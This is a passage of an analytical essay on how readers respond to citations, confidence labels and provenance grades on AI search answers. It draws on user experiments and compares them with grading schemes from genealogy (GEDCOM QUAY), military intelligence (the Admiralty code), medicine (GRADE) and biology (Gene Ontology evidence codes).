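Hearsay is likely to be common because the engines often cite social media. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that Facebook and Reddit were the second and fourth most common of the 5,380 sources in Oumi's audit. Many posts on these sites are not firsthand accounts, but some are, so an auditor would have to classify each one. Xu and colleagues left social media out of their check because it is hard to collect automatically, although YouTube, Facebook and Instagram made up about 13% of the citations. Leaving it out could have inflated their count of unsupported claims, because a claim supported only by a Facebook post would have counted as unsupported.

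Some auditors rate the quality of sources instead. Xu and colleagues used credibility scores from 0 to 1 for whole websites. The sites that Google cited averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for those on the first page of search results. A site-wide score gives the same value to an eyewitness report and a rumour on the same site, which is the weakness Jones sees in the term "primary source".

Agnoli and colleagues assessed individual pages with two checklists covering things such as named authors, dates and conflicts of interest. Higher scores on one checklist were associated with very slightly less accurate and complete answers, and higher scores on the other with slightly better ones. A grade based on either checklist would hardly help readers judge whether to believe an answer.

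### Labels beyond the citation

Some developers already offer labels more precise than a link to a page. Anthropic's Citations API, a service for software developers, returns the exact position of the supporting text in a document, according to Onweller and colleagues. That makes checking much quicker, but it doesn't grade the document or the informant.

HallOumi++ is closer to a grade because it gives claims labels such as "inferred", "embellishment", "common knowledge" and "lie", which are more specific than "supported" or "unsupported". Oumi had not released it publicly when Webb described it in April 2026. Its reported accuracy is based on Oumi's own hand checks, including one on 25 accurate overviews, and Webb gives no separate results for the finer labels. "Inferred" would suit the claim about the Oscars. "Lie" is a poor name for a label that a program assigns from the text alone, since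 an unsupported claim may be an honest mistake or even true.

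## Experiments and surveys on how readers use labels

An audit can establish whether a citation supports a claim, but not how readers interpret the citation. Researchers have tested how readers respond to fairly simple labels, such as numbered citations, links, coloured highlighting and confidence ratings. Most of these experiments measured what people said they trusted or believed, and only a few recorded their behaviour.

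### Citations that few people open

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 online participants ask ten questions each and rate their trust in ChatGPT's answers from 1 to 10. Some participants saw no citations, and others saw one or five per answer. Each citation was a number in brackets, and its web address appeared only when the participant moved the mouse over it.

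Of the 197 participants who saw citations, 87 saw random web addresses retrieved for other people's questions. The other 110 saw the top results of a Google search for the text of the answer. Ding and colleagues call these citations "valid" but don't report checking that the pages supported the answers. The software found the pages only after ChatGPT had answered, so the citations couldn't show where an answer came from.

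Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could easily be due to chance. In a statistical model that adjusts for age, education and similar factors, valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points. Random citations raised it by 0.27 points less, or about 0.13. That gain is small enough to be due to chance, though the paper concludes that even random citations raise trust. The analysis also treats ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people, which makes all the results look more certain than they are.

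Participants checked the citations for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or 9.8%. For the rest, a random citation looked exactly like a valid one. Random citations would have had to lower trust in the checked answers by almost three points to account for the whole 0.27 difference between random and valid citations. Checked answers with random citations had an average rating of 7.55, only about 0.6 below the average for all cited answers. Most of the difference therefore probably has another cause, such as chance differences between the two groups of people.

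People also gave lower ratings to answers whose citations they had checked. Ding and colleagues see this as support for the theory that trusting someone means not monitoring them. But participants chose when to check, so this is only a correlation. Doubt may have led them to check, or a disappointing web address may have lowered their trust. Participants who had checked a random citation didn't trust the next few answers any less, which is some evidence against the second explanation.

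### Broken and irrelevant references

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran a larger experiment in which 4,927 American adults saw the same AI-generated Google answers to nine searches, on topics such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. Randomly chosen groups saw the answers with references, with coloured highlighting, with feedback from supposed users, or with none of these. Participants rated each answer on five qualities, including accuracy and completeness, and the average of the five ratings was the trust score, from 1 to 7.

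References raised trust by 0.09 points. In some answers, Li and Aral replaced one reference with a broken link or an irrelevant page. Trust in those answers was only 0.02 points lower, which could be chance. This was a mild test, because a reader who opened any of the other references would have found nothing wrong. The result suggests that readers usually don't notice one bad reference, but they might still reject an answer if all its references were bad.

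The experiment's best example of false authority was unintentional. Google's answer about government policy to fight inflation recommended higher spending and lower taxes, which are used against deflation, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Li and Aral noticed the mistake and excluded the answer from their comparison of valid and invalid references. The references still raised trust in the answer, and this was one of only three topics on which the increase was statistically significant.

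The highlighting resembled a provenance label. Green meant that Google had found content similar to the statement, and orange meant that it had found conflicting content or nothing relevant. The paper concludes that highlighting lowers trust whether the system's confidence is high or low, but its figures don't quite support this. Nobody saw an answer with only green highlighting. Participants saw either both colours or only orange, and on average highlighting lowered trust by 0.157 points. Answers with only orange scored 0.338 points below those with both colours. If participants saw the two versions equally often, the separate effects were:

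both colours: −0.157 + 0.338 ÷ 2 = +0.01

only orange: −0.157 − 0.338 ÷ 2 = −0.33

Readers who saw a mixture of good and bad signs trusted the answer about as much as readers who saw no highlighting. They trusted an answer less only when all the highlights were warnings. That response is fairly sensible, but participants rated whole answers, so the experiment can't show whether they doubted the right sentences. Participants spent about five seconds less per page when there was highlighting, which suggests that the warnings didn't make them read more carefully.

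One group of readers saw a line stating what percentage of users had found such answers helpful. The software picked the percentage at random. High percentages (65% to 95%) produced trust scores 0.21 points above low ones (5% to 35%), more than twice the effect of references.

### Confidence labels and false authority

*When Should I Trust This?*, by Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), is the most direct test of false authority. They showed 5,151 American adults, all regular AI users, a screenshot of a chatbot answering one question about snake plant care, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug.

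Some participants saw a correct answer and others a wrong one. The errors in the wrong answers were advice to water the plant every day, multiplying force by mass instead of dividing, and a starting dose five times too high. Most participants also saw a sign of confidence, which was a label reading "high" or "low", a figure of 85% or 30%, or a phrase such as "Plant experts agree" next to icons for sources. The researchers assigned high and low confidence at random, so the confidence shown was unrelated to whether the answer was right.

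Participants then rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5. Among the roughly 4,100 who saw a sign of confidence, the average was 3.77 for high confidence and 3.62 for low. Correct answers also averaged 3.77, and wrong ones 3.62. The effect of confidence did not differ detectably between correct and wrong answers. If we assume that the two effects simply add up, the averages for the four combinations were approximately:

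| | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 3.85 | 3.70 |
| Wrong answer | 3.69 | 3.54 |

A wrong answer labeled high confidence therefore looked about as accurate as a correct answer labeled low confidence. False authority would produce this pattern, because belief in wrong answers depended on a label unrelated to their accuracy.

The experiment can't show how much of the difference came from "high" raising belief and how much from "low" reducing it, because the ratings of participants who saw no label did not differ reliably from those under any type of label.

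The effect was also small, at 0.15 points or about a sixth of a standard deviation. If we randomly picked one reader who saw high confidence and one who saw low confidence, the first would give the higher rating only about 55% of the time, leaving out ties. Participants had no reason to study the screenshot closely, and the effect might be larger or smaller when people have to act on an answer. But whether the answer was correct made just as little difference to their ratings.

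Readers who follow labels in this way would benefit from accurate ones. Let a be the share of correct answers that a developer labels "high", and b the share of wrong answers that get the same label. If readers respond as they did here, the difference in perceived accuracy between correct and wrong answers is:

difference = 0.15 × (1 + a − b)

With uninformative labels, a equals b and the difference stays at 0.15. Perfect labels would double it to 0.30. Labels from the model in the earlier example, which grades 90% of true claims and 60% of false ones "high", would raise it to about 0.20. Labels that were always wrong would reduce it to zero. On these figures, a label's accuracy matters more than whether there is a label.

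At the end, Warren and colleagues told participants whether the answer had been correct. This affected trust far more than any label had, and the differences in trust between types of label disappeared. Trust fell by an average of 0.57 points among people who had seen high confidence and 0.41 among those who had seen low confidence, and the paper reports that confident errors caused especially steep losses. The larger drop is partly because high confidence had raised people's trust to begin with. Still, a developer who labels too many claims "high" may lose users' trust if they discover the errors, though in everyday use they often don't.

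### What readers think "confidence" means

Before the experiment, Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users aged 16 to 29 about similar labels. They all wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what a figure such as 85% meant. Their interpretations included:

- the probability that the answer is correct
- the share of the answer that is accurate
- the share of the answer that comes from the cited source

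Some participants switched between interpretations during the interview. The first two interpretations are about truth, and the third is about support. The first two still lead to different expectations. If an answer makes 20 claims, the first implies a 15% chance that the answer as a whole is wrong, while the second implies that three of the claims are wrong.

One participant assumed that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, and concluded, "So I wouldn't need to do that." Another would instead use the label to decide how much research to do. A sample of eight young people is too small to show how common each interpretation is, but their confusion supports Mills's rule that writers should explain their qualifiers.

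Participants also wanted to see the relevant passage from a source, so they wouldn't have to search a whole page. One suggested marking the parts of an answer that needed fact-checking, which would be a simple form of claim-by-claim labelling.

### The gap between trust and behaviour

People report checking AI answers more often than experiments suggest. In a survey of 1,000 American AI users by Warren and colleagues, 947 said they verified answers some of the time, 39 said never and 14 said always. Ding and colleagues, using mouse tracking, found that participants looked at citations for only 9.8% of cited answers. The two results are compatible because "some of the time" could mean rarely, and the survey's most common method of checking was to look for information elsewhere online, which mouse tracking would have missed. One of the least common methods was asking the chatbot how confident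 it was.

*PaperTrail* compared ordinary citations with a claim-by-claim display and measured trust and behaviour in the same people. Martin-Boyle and colleagues gave 26 NASA researchers two model-written drafts of about 300 words on four papers about Mars missions. With ordinary citations, the researchers could click on parts of the model's answers to see the source passage. The claim-by-claim display also showed, in red, relevant claims that the answers had left out.

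The researchers' trust in the model averaged 4.22 out of 7 with ordinary citations and 3.68 with the detailed display. To measure how heavily they relied on the model, the study calculated how much of the draft survived, ignoring very common words:

reliance = 1 − words added, deleted or replaced ÷ words in the longer version

Reliance was 0.73 with ordinary citations and 0.75 with the detailed display. In both cases, the researchers changed about a quarter of the text.

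Time pressure is one likely reason participants didn't act on their doubts. The instructions suggested about 20 minutes per draft, and the system took around 90 seconds to answer a new question. One participant wrote: "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". Participants also rated the detailed display as harder to use, and some found it cluttered on a laptop.

The measure of reliance could also miss the most useful edits. A researcher who used the display to find and delete one false claim would have changed only a few words, while one who rewrote the whole draft in a different style would have appeared very independent. Martin-Boyle and colleagues didn't count the errors left in the final texts, and with only 26 participants, a modest change in behaviour would have been hard to detect. The study therefore shows that lower trust doesn't necessarily lead to more editing,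 but it doesn't show whether the detailed labels improved accuracy.

Labels help when they make readers doubt false claims more than true ones. *PaperTrail* measured only trust in the model as a whole, so the drop in trust it found doesn't by itself show that the labels helped. If the drafts were mostly accurate, a general drop in trust could make readers worse at judging them.

### Crowd users and researchers

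Visitors to the public website Search Arena ask a question, see answers from two unnamed AI search systems and vote for the better one. In *Search Arena* (2025), Miroyan, Wu and colleagues analysed more than 12,000 of these votes and found that people preferred answers with more citations.

For about 800 conversations, another model judged whether each citation supported its claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant. Miroyan and colleagues then estimated how strongly each kind was associated with winning. The coefficient (β) was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. For two otherwise equal answers, the coefficient can be converted into a chance of winning:

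P(win) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β))

By this formula, an answer with about one standard deviation more supporting citations than its rival would win 57% of the time. The same advantage in irrelevant citations also gives 57%. Contradicting citations had no clear effect.

These are correlations, and answers with many citations may have been better in other ways. But if voters had regularly opened the cited pages, supporting citations should have had a clear advantage over irrelevant ones. Developers also use human votes of this kind to teach models which answers people prefer, so a model trained on these votes could learn that irrelevant citations are almost as good as supporting ones.

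Researchers seem to have been more discriminating. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,249 choices that 102 researchers made between pairs of answers to scientific questions in SciArena, a similar comparison. The analysis adjusted for answer length and for how much the answers differed in content.

The researchers preferred fewer citations but a greater variety of sources. Hou and colleagues measured variety as:

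diversity = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is each source's share of an answer's citations. Diversity is 2 for four citations to four different papers and 0 for four citations to the same paper. An increase of one standard deviation in diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, while an increase of one standard deviation in the number of citations lowered it by 3.5 points.

A second set of 169 comparisons, with PhD-level judges, showed the same pattern more strongly. Diversity raised the chance of winning by 11.7 points, and the number of citations lowered it by 6.5 points. An increase of one standard deviation in mismatches between the numbers in the text and the reference list lowered the chance of winning by 10.1 points.

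Expertise could explain why these results differ from those of *Search Arena*. Researchers read reference lists as part of their work and know that a long list may be padding. Similarly, Li and Aral found that in the general population, references raised trust more among people without a college degree than among those with one.

But the two analyses measured different things. Hou and colleagues never tested whether the cited papers supported the claims, so their judges might have been misled by irrelevant citations as easily as the visitors to *Search Arena*. Readers can spot a missing entry in a reference list without opening any source. SciArena also covers only science, while visitors to *Search Arena* can ask about anything. To properly test the effect of expertise, researchers would have to show the same answers to experts and non-experts and randomly replace some of the supporting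 citations with irrelevant ones.

A preference for diverse sources isn't quite what a genealogist would want either, because four web pages that copied one mistaken birth date would have a diversity of 2, the same as four independent records.

### Evidence that sources help

The best evidence in favour of labels comes from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), which tested how people used a model's answers when these came with explanations or sources. According to a summary by Martin-Boyle and colleagues, explanations made people rely more on the model whether it was right or wrong, while sources made them less likely to accept its wrong answers and supported reliance on its correct ones. Provenance labels should have the same two effects as the sources in this study.

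Warren and colleagues report that sources also made people more confident in their own responses and appeared to make the model more credible. People who verified the sources became better at telling when they could rely on the model, though some overreliance remained. The benefit seems to depend at least partly on readers opening the sources, which participants rarely did in Ding and colleagues' experiment.

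The two experiments don't necessarily conflict. Kim and colleagues studied whether people could tell right answers from wrong ones, while Ding and colleagues asked for a trust rating and gave participants little reason to check anything. People may use sources well when they need the right answer and largely ignore them otherwise. Label design could also matter. Warren and colleagues cite research in which people engaged more with sources when the evidence opened inside the answer, for example from a dropdown button, than when they had to follow a link.

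Warren and colleagues report that Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) found that highlighting uncertain parts of an answer reduced overreliance but also made people more likely to reject correct answers. A label such as "from memory" could likewise make readers more likely to reject true claims, such as the remark about Hull.

### Genealogical labels are untested on readers

None of the labels in these experiments separates source, informant and evidence. A numbered citation identifies a document but doesn't show whether it is an original or a copy. *PaperTrail*'s detailed display connects claims to passages but doesn't show whether the writer had firsthand knowledge. A confidence label combines everything into one grade, whereas genealogists make separate judgments and intelligence analysts use two-part ratings.

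A three-part label could give readers better reasons for doubt. Unlike "low confidence", "derivative record, undetermined informant" shows them what to look for next. But the terms could make weak claims seem authoritative. "Original", "primary" and "direct" sound like praise to someone who doesn't know the definitions, yet two of them applied even to the newspaper's hearsay about the "Egyptians". If readers can't agree on what "confidence" means, many will probably misunderstand "primary information" too. Models, at least, accept false claims more readily when the text names an impressive source.

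If ratings vary as much as they did in Warren and colleagues' study, an experiment on readers needs about 580 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.15-point difference between labelled and unlabelled claims. Testing whether a label helps readers tell true claims from false ones takes more people, because researchers have to compare its effect on true claims with its effect on false ones. If those two effects differ by 0.15 points, the experiment needs about 1,150 people in each of four groups, or 4,600 in total. It could use fewer people if each person rated several claims.

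## The record of fields that already grade single facts

Family historians, intelligence officers, medical reviewers and biologists have attached grades or evidence codes to large numbers of items, in some cases for decades. People assigned most of these labels, so the results apply to language models only by analogy, but they show what happens to labels when busy people assign them and strangers read them.

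### One number for a family-tree citation

Family-tree programs exchange data in a format called GEDCOM, short for Genealogical Data Communication. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints developed it, and FamilySearch, the church's genealogical organisation, publishes the specification. A user who cites a source for a fact can add a code from 0 to 3, known by its tag, QUAY. According to FamilySearch's *Quality of data*, the code indicates "the credibility of a piece of information, based on its supporting evidence". In paraphrase, the values are:

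| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | unreliable evidence, or an estimate |
| 1 | questionable evidence, such as an interview, a census, an oral genealogy or a source that may be biased |
| 2 | secondary evidence, officially recorded some time after the event |
| 3 | direct and primary evidence, or a conclusion that the evidence as a whole favours |

The scale inconsistently merges Mills's three rows into one number. Code 3 covers evidence that is both "direct" (a class of evidence) and "primary" (a class of information), but it also covers conclusions reached by weighing many items, none of which has to be direct or primary. FamilySearch's definition of code 1 gives an autobiography as an example of possible bias, but an autobiography is also direct, firsthand evidence of when its author married, which would qualify it for code 3.

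Suppose a user enters 1862 or 1863 as Anna Reid's year of birth and cites the burial register. Code 0 is defensible because the year is an estimate from her age at death, code 1 because nobody knows who supplied the age, and code 2 because the register is an official record from long after her birth. Someone who receives the file sees only the digit. Some loss of information is unavoidable, because Mills's chart allows 27 combinations of classes and QUAY has four values, so at least one code has to cover seven or more combinations.

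FamilySearch warns that the QUAY code doesn't remove the recipient's need to evaluate the evidence. It also notes that some programs use the code to rank conflicting information and display the most likely version first. The chapter *Lineage-linked Grammar* in an older specification goes further and allows QUAY to mark the "preferred" version when, for example, a person may have been born in New York in 1840 or in Pennsylvania in 1837. The code doesn't show whether a user preferred New York because the evidence is better or only because the rest of the tree already places the family there.

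More meaning can be lost when another program displays the code. One version of webtrees, a program for publishing family trees online, displays code 3 as "primary evidence". Mills inferred that Thérèse and Cécile Christophe were sisters from eight records, none of which states the relationship. A user who accepted that argument could correctly give the citations a 3 because the evidence as a whole favours it. Visitors to the website would then see "primary evidence" for a relationship that no known witness described, and could give the claim more authority than it deserves.

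Gigatrees' *Reliability Assessments* describes a program that calculates a grade for every claim from the QUAY code and the type of source. It has twelve levels, including "unsupported", "reported", "probable" and "proven". If a claim has several sources, the program uses the one with the best quality. This has the advantage that ten copies of a weak source don't add up to a strong one. The drawback is that a single mistake can determine the grade. Suppose a user wrongly gives the top code to one weak source in ten. The chance that at least one of n weak sources has the top code is:

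1 − 0.9ⁿ

The chance of an inflated grade is 10% for a claim with one weak source and 41% for a claim with five. Careful users who cite everything they find would therefore see inflated grades more often than users who cite only one source.

Some programs, such as RootsMagic, have separate fields in each citation for classifying the source, the information and the evidence. But standard GEDCOM offers only QUAY for such judgments, so a transfer preserves the separate classes only if both programs support the same extension. It is also unclear how often users fill in QUAY, or how often two users would choose the same value.

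### Two ratings for an intelligence report

Intelligence services instead made the grader give two ratings, under a scheme usually called the Admiralty code. British naval intelligence developed it during the Second World War, and NATO later adopted it (Kelly, Budescu and colleagues, 2025).

| Source reliability | Information credibility |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
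| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: cannot be judged | 6: cannot be judged |

The letter describes the source's record, and the number describes how likely the report is to be true given everything else that is known. Suppose an informant whose reports have usually been right says that a convoy will leave on Friday. If other information makes this possible but nothing confirms it, the report is a B3. The same report from a stranger would be an F3.

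The best evidence on how officers used the code in its first decades is in Samet's *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (1975). Under the US Army's manual at the time, officers were supposed to judge the second rating, called "accuracy", independently of the first. Samet describes a field exercise, reported by Baker, McKendry and Mace in 1968, in which officers mostly did not do this. In 87% of the rated reports, the letter and the number held the same position on their scales, as in A1, B2 or C3. B2 alone made up 74% of the reports, and A1 and B2 together 80%.

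Because so many reports were rated B2, many ratings would have matched even if officers had chosen the letter and number independently. But independent choices would have matched in at most about 69% of reports, well short of the actual 87%. This limit holds because only 13% of reports had mismatched ratings, so the share rated B and the share rated 2 can add up to at most 161%.

The grid of 36 codes therefore carried far less information than it could have. By the entropy formula, ratings with these percentages carry at most as much information as four codes that officers use equally often.

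One reason for the overlap is sensible. Samet points out that if an officer knows only who sent a report, the best estimate of its truth is how often that source has been right, so a report from a usually reliable source is rated "probably true". Kelly and colleagues cite later work by Miron, Patten and Halpin (1978) which suggests that officers use a source's reliability to judge a report's credibility, but don't use the report's credibility to judge the source.

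If the officer rated the convoy report "possibly true" partly because the informant is usually reliable, a reader who thinks the rating reflects only the content may count that reliability twice. This is the same mistake as counting a copied record as a second witness.

Copied reports can also raise the credibility rating directly, because the top rating, 1, is for reports that other sources confirm. Samet asks what an officer should do when a few sources confirm one another on something highly improbable. If two informants heard about the convoy from the same barman, their agreement is no reason to change B3 to B1, but the officer would have to know about the barman to see that.

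### How officers and analysts read the two ratings

Samet tested 37 army captains who were near the end of an intelligence course. In one task, one of the two ratings was missing and they had to estimate it from the other. Ten treated the letter and number ratings as independent, while the other 27 expected them to match. Prior experience with the code made no obvious difference, since half of the ten had some.

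The captains also estimated the chance that a reported attack would happen, for each combination from A1 to E5. Their average answers ranged from 96% for A1 to 14% for E5. Moving one step down the credibility scale (the number) lowered the estimate by about 15 percentage points, compared with 7 points for one step down the reliability scale (the letter).

Officers also found the accuracy rating harder to get right. Samet describes a follow-up study by Baker and Mace in which officers on an intelligence course rated reports for which the school had official solutions. Their reliability ratings differed from the school's about 15% of the time, and their accuracy ratings 49% of the time. The official solutions may not all have been right, but accuracy ratings that differ from them half the time can't be very dependable.

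The captains ranked the combinations in much the same order, with an average correlation of 0.89 between two captains' rankings, where 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed much less about what each rating meant. Some took "fairly reliable" to mean that a source was right 40% of the time, and others 80%. Their interpretations of "possibly true" had the same range, so when one officer writes "possibly true" to mean 80%, a colleague may read it as 40%. The code worked reasonably well for deciding which of two reports to read first, but not for deciding whether to act on either of them.

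Kelly and colleagues ran a similar experiment half a century later with 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts and 175 members of the public. Participants saw the codes without any reports and rated each code on scales from 0 to 100. The table compares codes that combine a favorable grade with an unfavorable one. The figures from Samet's report are approximate because the surviving scan is poor.

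| Better source | Better information | Samet's captains: chance of the event | Kelly's analysts: which is more accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A5 | E1 | 38% and 75% | E1, by a small margin |
| A3 | C1 | 74% and 87% | no clear difference |
| C5 | E3 | 25% and 40% | no clear difference |

The analysts gave the two ratings nearly equal weight. Kelly and colleagues suggest that the difference arose because Samet described a plausible event, while their own study showed only the codes. Another possible reason is that Samet's captains filled in all 25 combinations on one sheet, which made it easy to apply a consistent rule.

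The wording of the question also mattered. When Kelly and colleagues asked how trustworthy the information was, analysts favoured the better source in all three pairs, and the public did so in two. Yet the question was about the information, and an "improbable" report doesn't become more probable because its source has a good record. Developers who put the word "trust" on a label may lead readers to consider who supplied a claim when they should be considering whether it is true.

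*Meta-informational cue inconsistency and judgment of information accuracy* (Mandel, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) also tested whether mismatched ratings are harder to use, by showing analysts the same codes twice. According to Kelly and colleagues, analysts' second answers were closer to their first for matching codes such as A1 than for conflicting ones such as A5. But the scoring method favoured answers near the ends of the scale, where codes such as A1 and E5 usually fall.

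When Kelly and colleagues rescored the same data with a method that slightly penalises extreme answers, the result reversed, with an average error of 0.30 for matching codes and 0.20 for moderately mismatched ones. To avoid this problem, they compared C3, which matches but gets middling answers, with the two most conflicting codes. Analysts were more consistent on C3 than on E1, but the difference between C3 and A5 could have been chance. Conflicting labels may well be harder to interpret, but these experiments don't establish that they are.

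Samet concluded that the Army should replace both ratings with one estimate of how likely a report is to be true, while keeping a separate record of how often each source had been right. A single number would prevent readers from counting the source twice. Of the 37 captains, 21 favoured a single scale and 16 opposed it. As with any confidence score, though, a reader who sees only "60%" can't tell whether to investigate the informant or the story.

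Kelly and colleagues mention another proposal, by Icard, that sorts sources into three classes by honesty and their content into three by truth. It describes each of the nine combinations in words, so readers don't have to work out what a false report from an honest source means. Kelly and colleagues recommend testing the proposal against the Admiralty code.

### Grades for a body of evidence in medicine

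Medical reviewers often use GRADE to rate their certainty about a treatment's effect as high, moderate, low or very low. They grade the combined evidence on one outcome, such as a drug's effect on strokes, rather than individual studies. The same trials can therefore provide high-certainty evidence about blood pressure and low-certainty evidence about strokes, if very few patients had a stroke.

Evidence from randomised trials starts at "high", and evidence from observational studies usually starts at "low". Reviewers can lower the grade for five reasons:

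- risk of bias in the studies
- results that conflict
- patients, treatments or outcomes that differ from those in the question
- too little data for a precise estimate
- signs that some results were never published

Reviewers can also raise a rating, mostly for observational studies, for example when the effect is very large. Suppose five randomised trials suggest that a drug prevents strokes, but the patients knew who was getting it and only 30 had strokes. A reviewer might start at "high", lower the rating one level for risk of bias and another for imprecision, and finish at "low".

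This is a single grade, like QUAY, but QUAY gives readers only the final digit, while reviewers here are expected to publish their reasons for each change of level. A reader who thinks patients' knowledge couldn't have affected the number of strokes can disagree with that step and keep the rest.

Reviewers can still disagree on the steps after they are published, as they do over risk of bias. If two reviewers had an independent 90% chance of agreeing on each of the five reasons, they would agree on all five only about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). They could still reach the same grade for different reasons, and a study that compared only the final grades would count that as agreement.

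A "low" rating means that the true effect may be quite different from the estimate, so a drug with low-certainty evidence could turn out to be very effective. Readers can easily mistake the rating for a verdict on the treatment. They might likewise take a "low" label on a model's claim to mean that the claim is probably false, when nobody has looked for good evidence yet.

Reviewers assign a GRADE rating after a systematic search, so the rating is closer to the Genealogical Proof Standard than to a tag on a citation. A model that read one trial and labeled its result "high certainty" would be using GRADE's term without doing the search that the term implies. The 22 open models that graded medical claims without seeing any studies had even less basis for their grades.

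### Codes for how biologists know what a gene does

The Gene Ontology is a shared vocabulary for describing what genes and their products do. When a database links a gene to a Gene Ontology term, the entry includes a reference and an evidence code that indicates how the link was established. Some of these codes have close counterparts in genealogy.

| Code | Basis for the entry | Nearest genealogical idea |
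|---|---|---|
| IDA | an experiment that tested the function directly | direct evidence |
| ISS | similarity to the sequence of another gene | indirect evidence |
| TAS | an author's statement that refers to an identifiable original source | secondary information with a known source |
| NAS | an author's statement with no such reference | undetermined information |
| IEA | software, with no curator reviewing the individual entry | no counterpart |
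| ND | a curator looked and found no data | a negative finding |

ND is the most useful code for comparison because it lets users distinguish a gene that a curator has researched without success from one that nobody has examined. Most labels proposed for language models lack this distinction. A claim labelled "from memory, no document found" could mean that the model searched fifty pages or none.

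Suppose a laboratory shows that a human protein breaks down a certain sugar, and a curator enters the function with the code IDA. A second curator notices that a mouse protein has a very similar sequence and enters the same function with ISS. Software then transfers it to the rat protein with IEA. The database now has three entries with different codes, all based on one experiment. If the experiment was wrong, all three entries lose their support. The codes alone don't show this shared dependence, but a curator who uses ISS is also supposed to record the gene used for comparison, so a careful user can trace the chain back to the laboratory.

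The Gene Ontology Consortium, which maintains the vocabulary, warns users not to treat the evidence codes as measures of quality. A code describes a type of evidence, and one direct experiment can be much better than another. Many users rank the codes anyway, and they commonly discard every entry coded IEA because they assume that entries nobody reviewed are unreliable. Since software produces the large majority of entries, this removes most of the database, including many correct entries.

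A researcher testing a program that predicts gene functions should leave out database entries predicted by other programs, because the programs may all make the same mistakes. Someone who wants a first idea of what an unstudied gene does has good reason to keep those entries. Both can select the entries that suit them because the database's codes describe how each entry was produced. They couldn't do this if the database had replaced the codes with "high" and "low".

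### What training and checking changed

Training had a limited effect on how people used the Admiralty code. Samet's captains with experience of the code scored 71% on a quiz about the wording of the scales, and those without scored 55%, but knowing the definitions better didn't noticeably help them rate reliability and accuracy independently. When asked whether they could truly do so, 24 of the 37 captains said no. Kelly and colleagues' analysts also interpreted the codes much as the general public did, although 62% of the analysts already knew the scales and only 13% of the public did. Most analysts don't assign such ratings every day, so a more specialised group might do better.

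Baker and Mace gave officers a flow chart that replaced the rating decision with a series of simple questions, but the officers' ratings did not improve. This suggests that adding a list of questions to a model's prompt may not fix its labels. But simple questions only help if the grader can answer them, and "Has another source confirmed this?" is hard to answer without knowing where the other source got its information.

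Over 80% of the captains blamed these problems on officers' inability to apply the code correctly rather than on its scales. Samet disagreed, and the evidence mostly supports that view. If trained officers, untrained civilians and people with a flow chart all have similar difficulties, better instructions are unlikely to be enough.

Samet also criticised the two "cannot be judged" ratings, F and 6, for letting officers avoid difficult evaluations. That may be too harsh, because an officer who knows nothing about a source needs a way to say so. The same problem arises with an "undetermined" label on a model's claims.

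To make likelihood ratings well calibrated, Samet suggested using a computer to show officers how far off their ratings had been. This would train them on results, which the flow chart didn't do. Such training would be much harder with the full set of Admiralty codes, because most of them are rare. In the field exercise, the 30 combinations in which the letter and number didn't match made up 13% of the ratings, or about 0.4% each on average. To collect 100 examples of a typical one, the Army would have had to rate about 23,000 reports and then find out which of the 100 were true.
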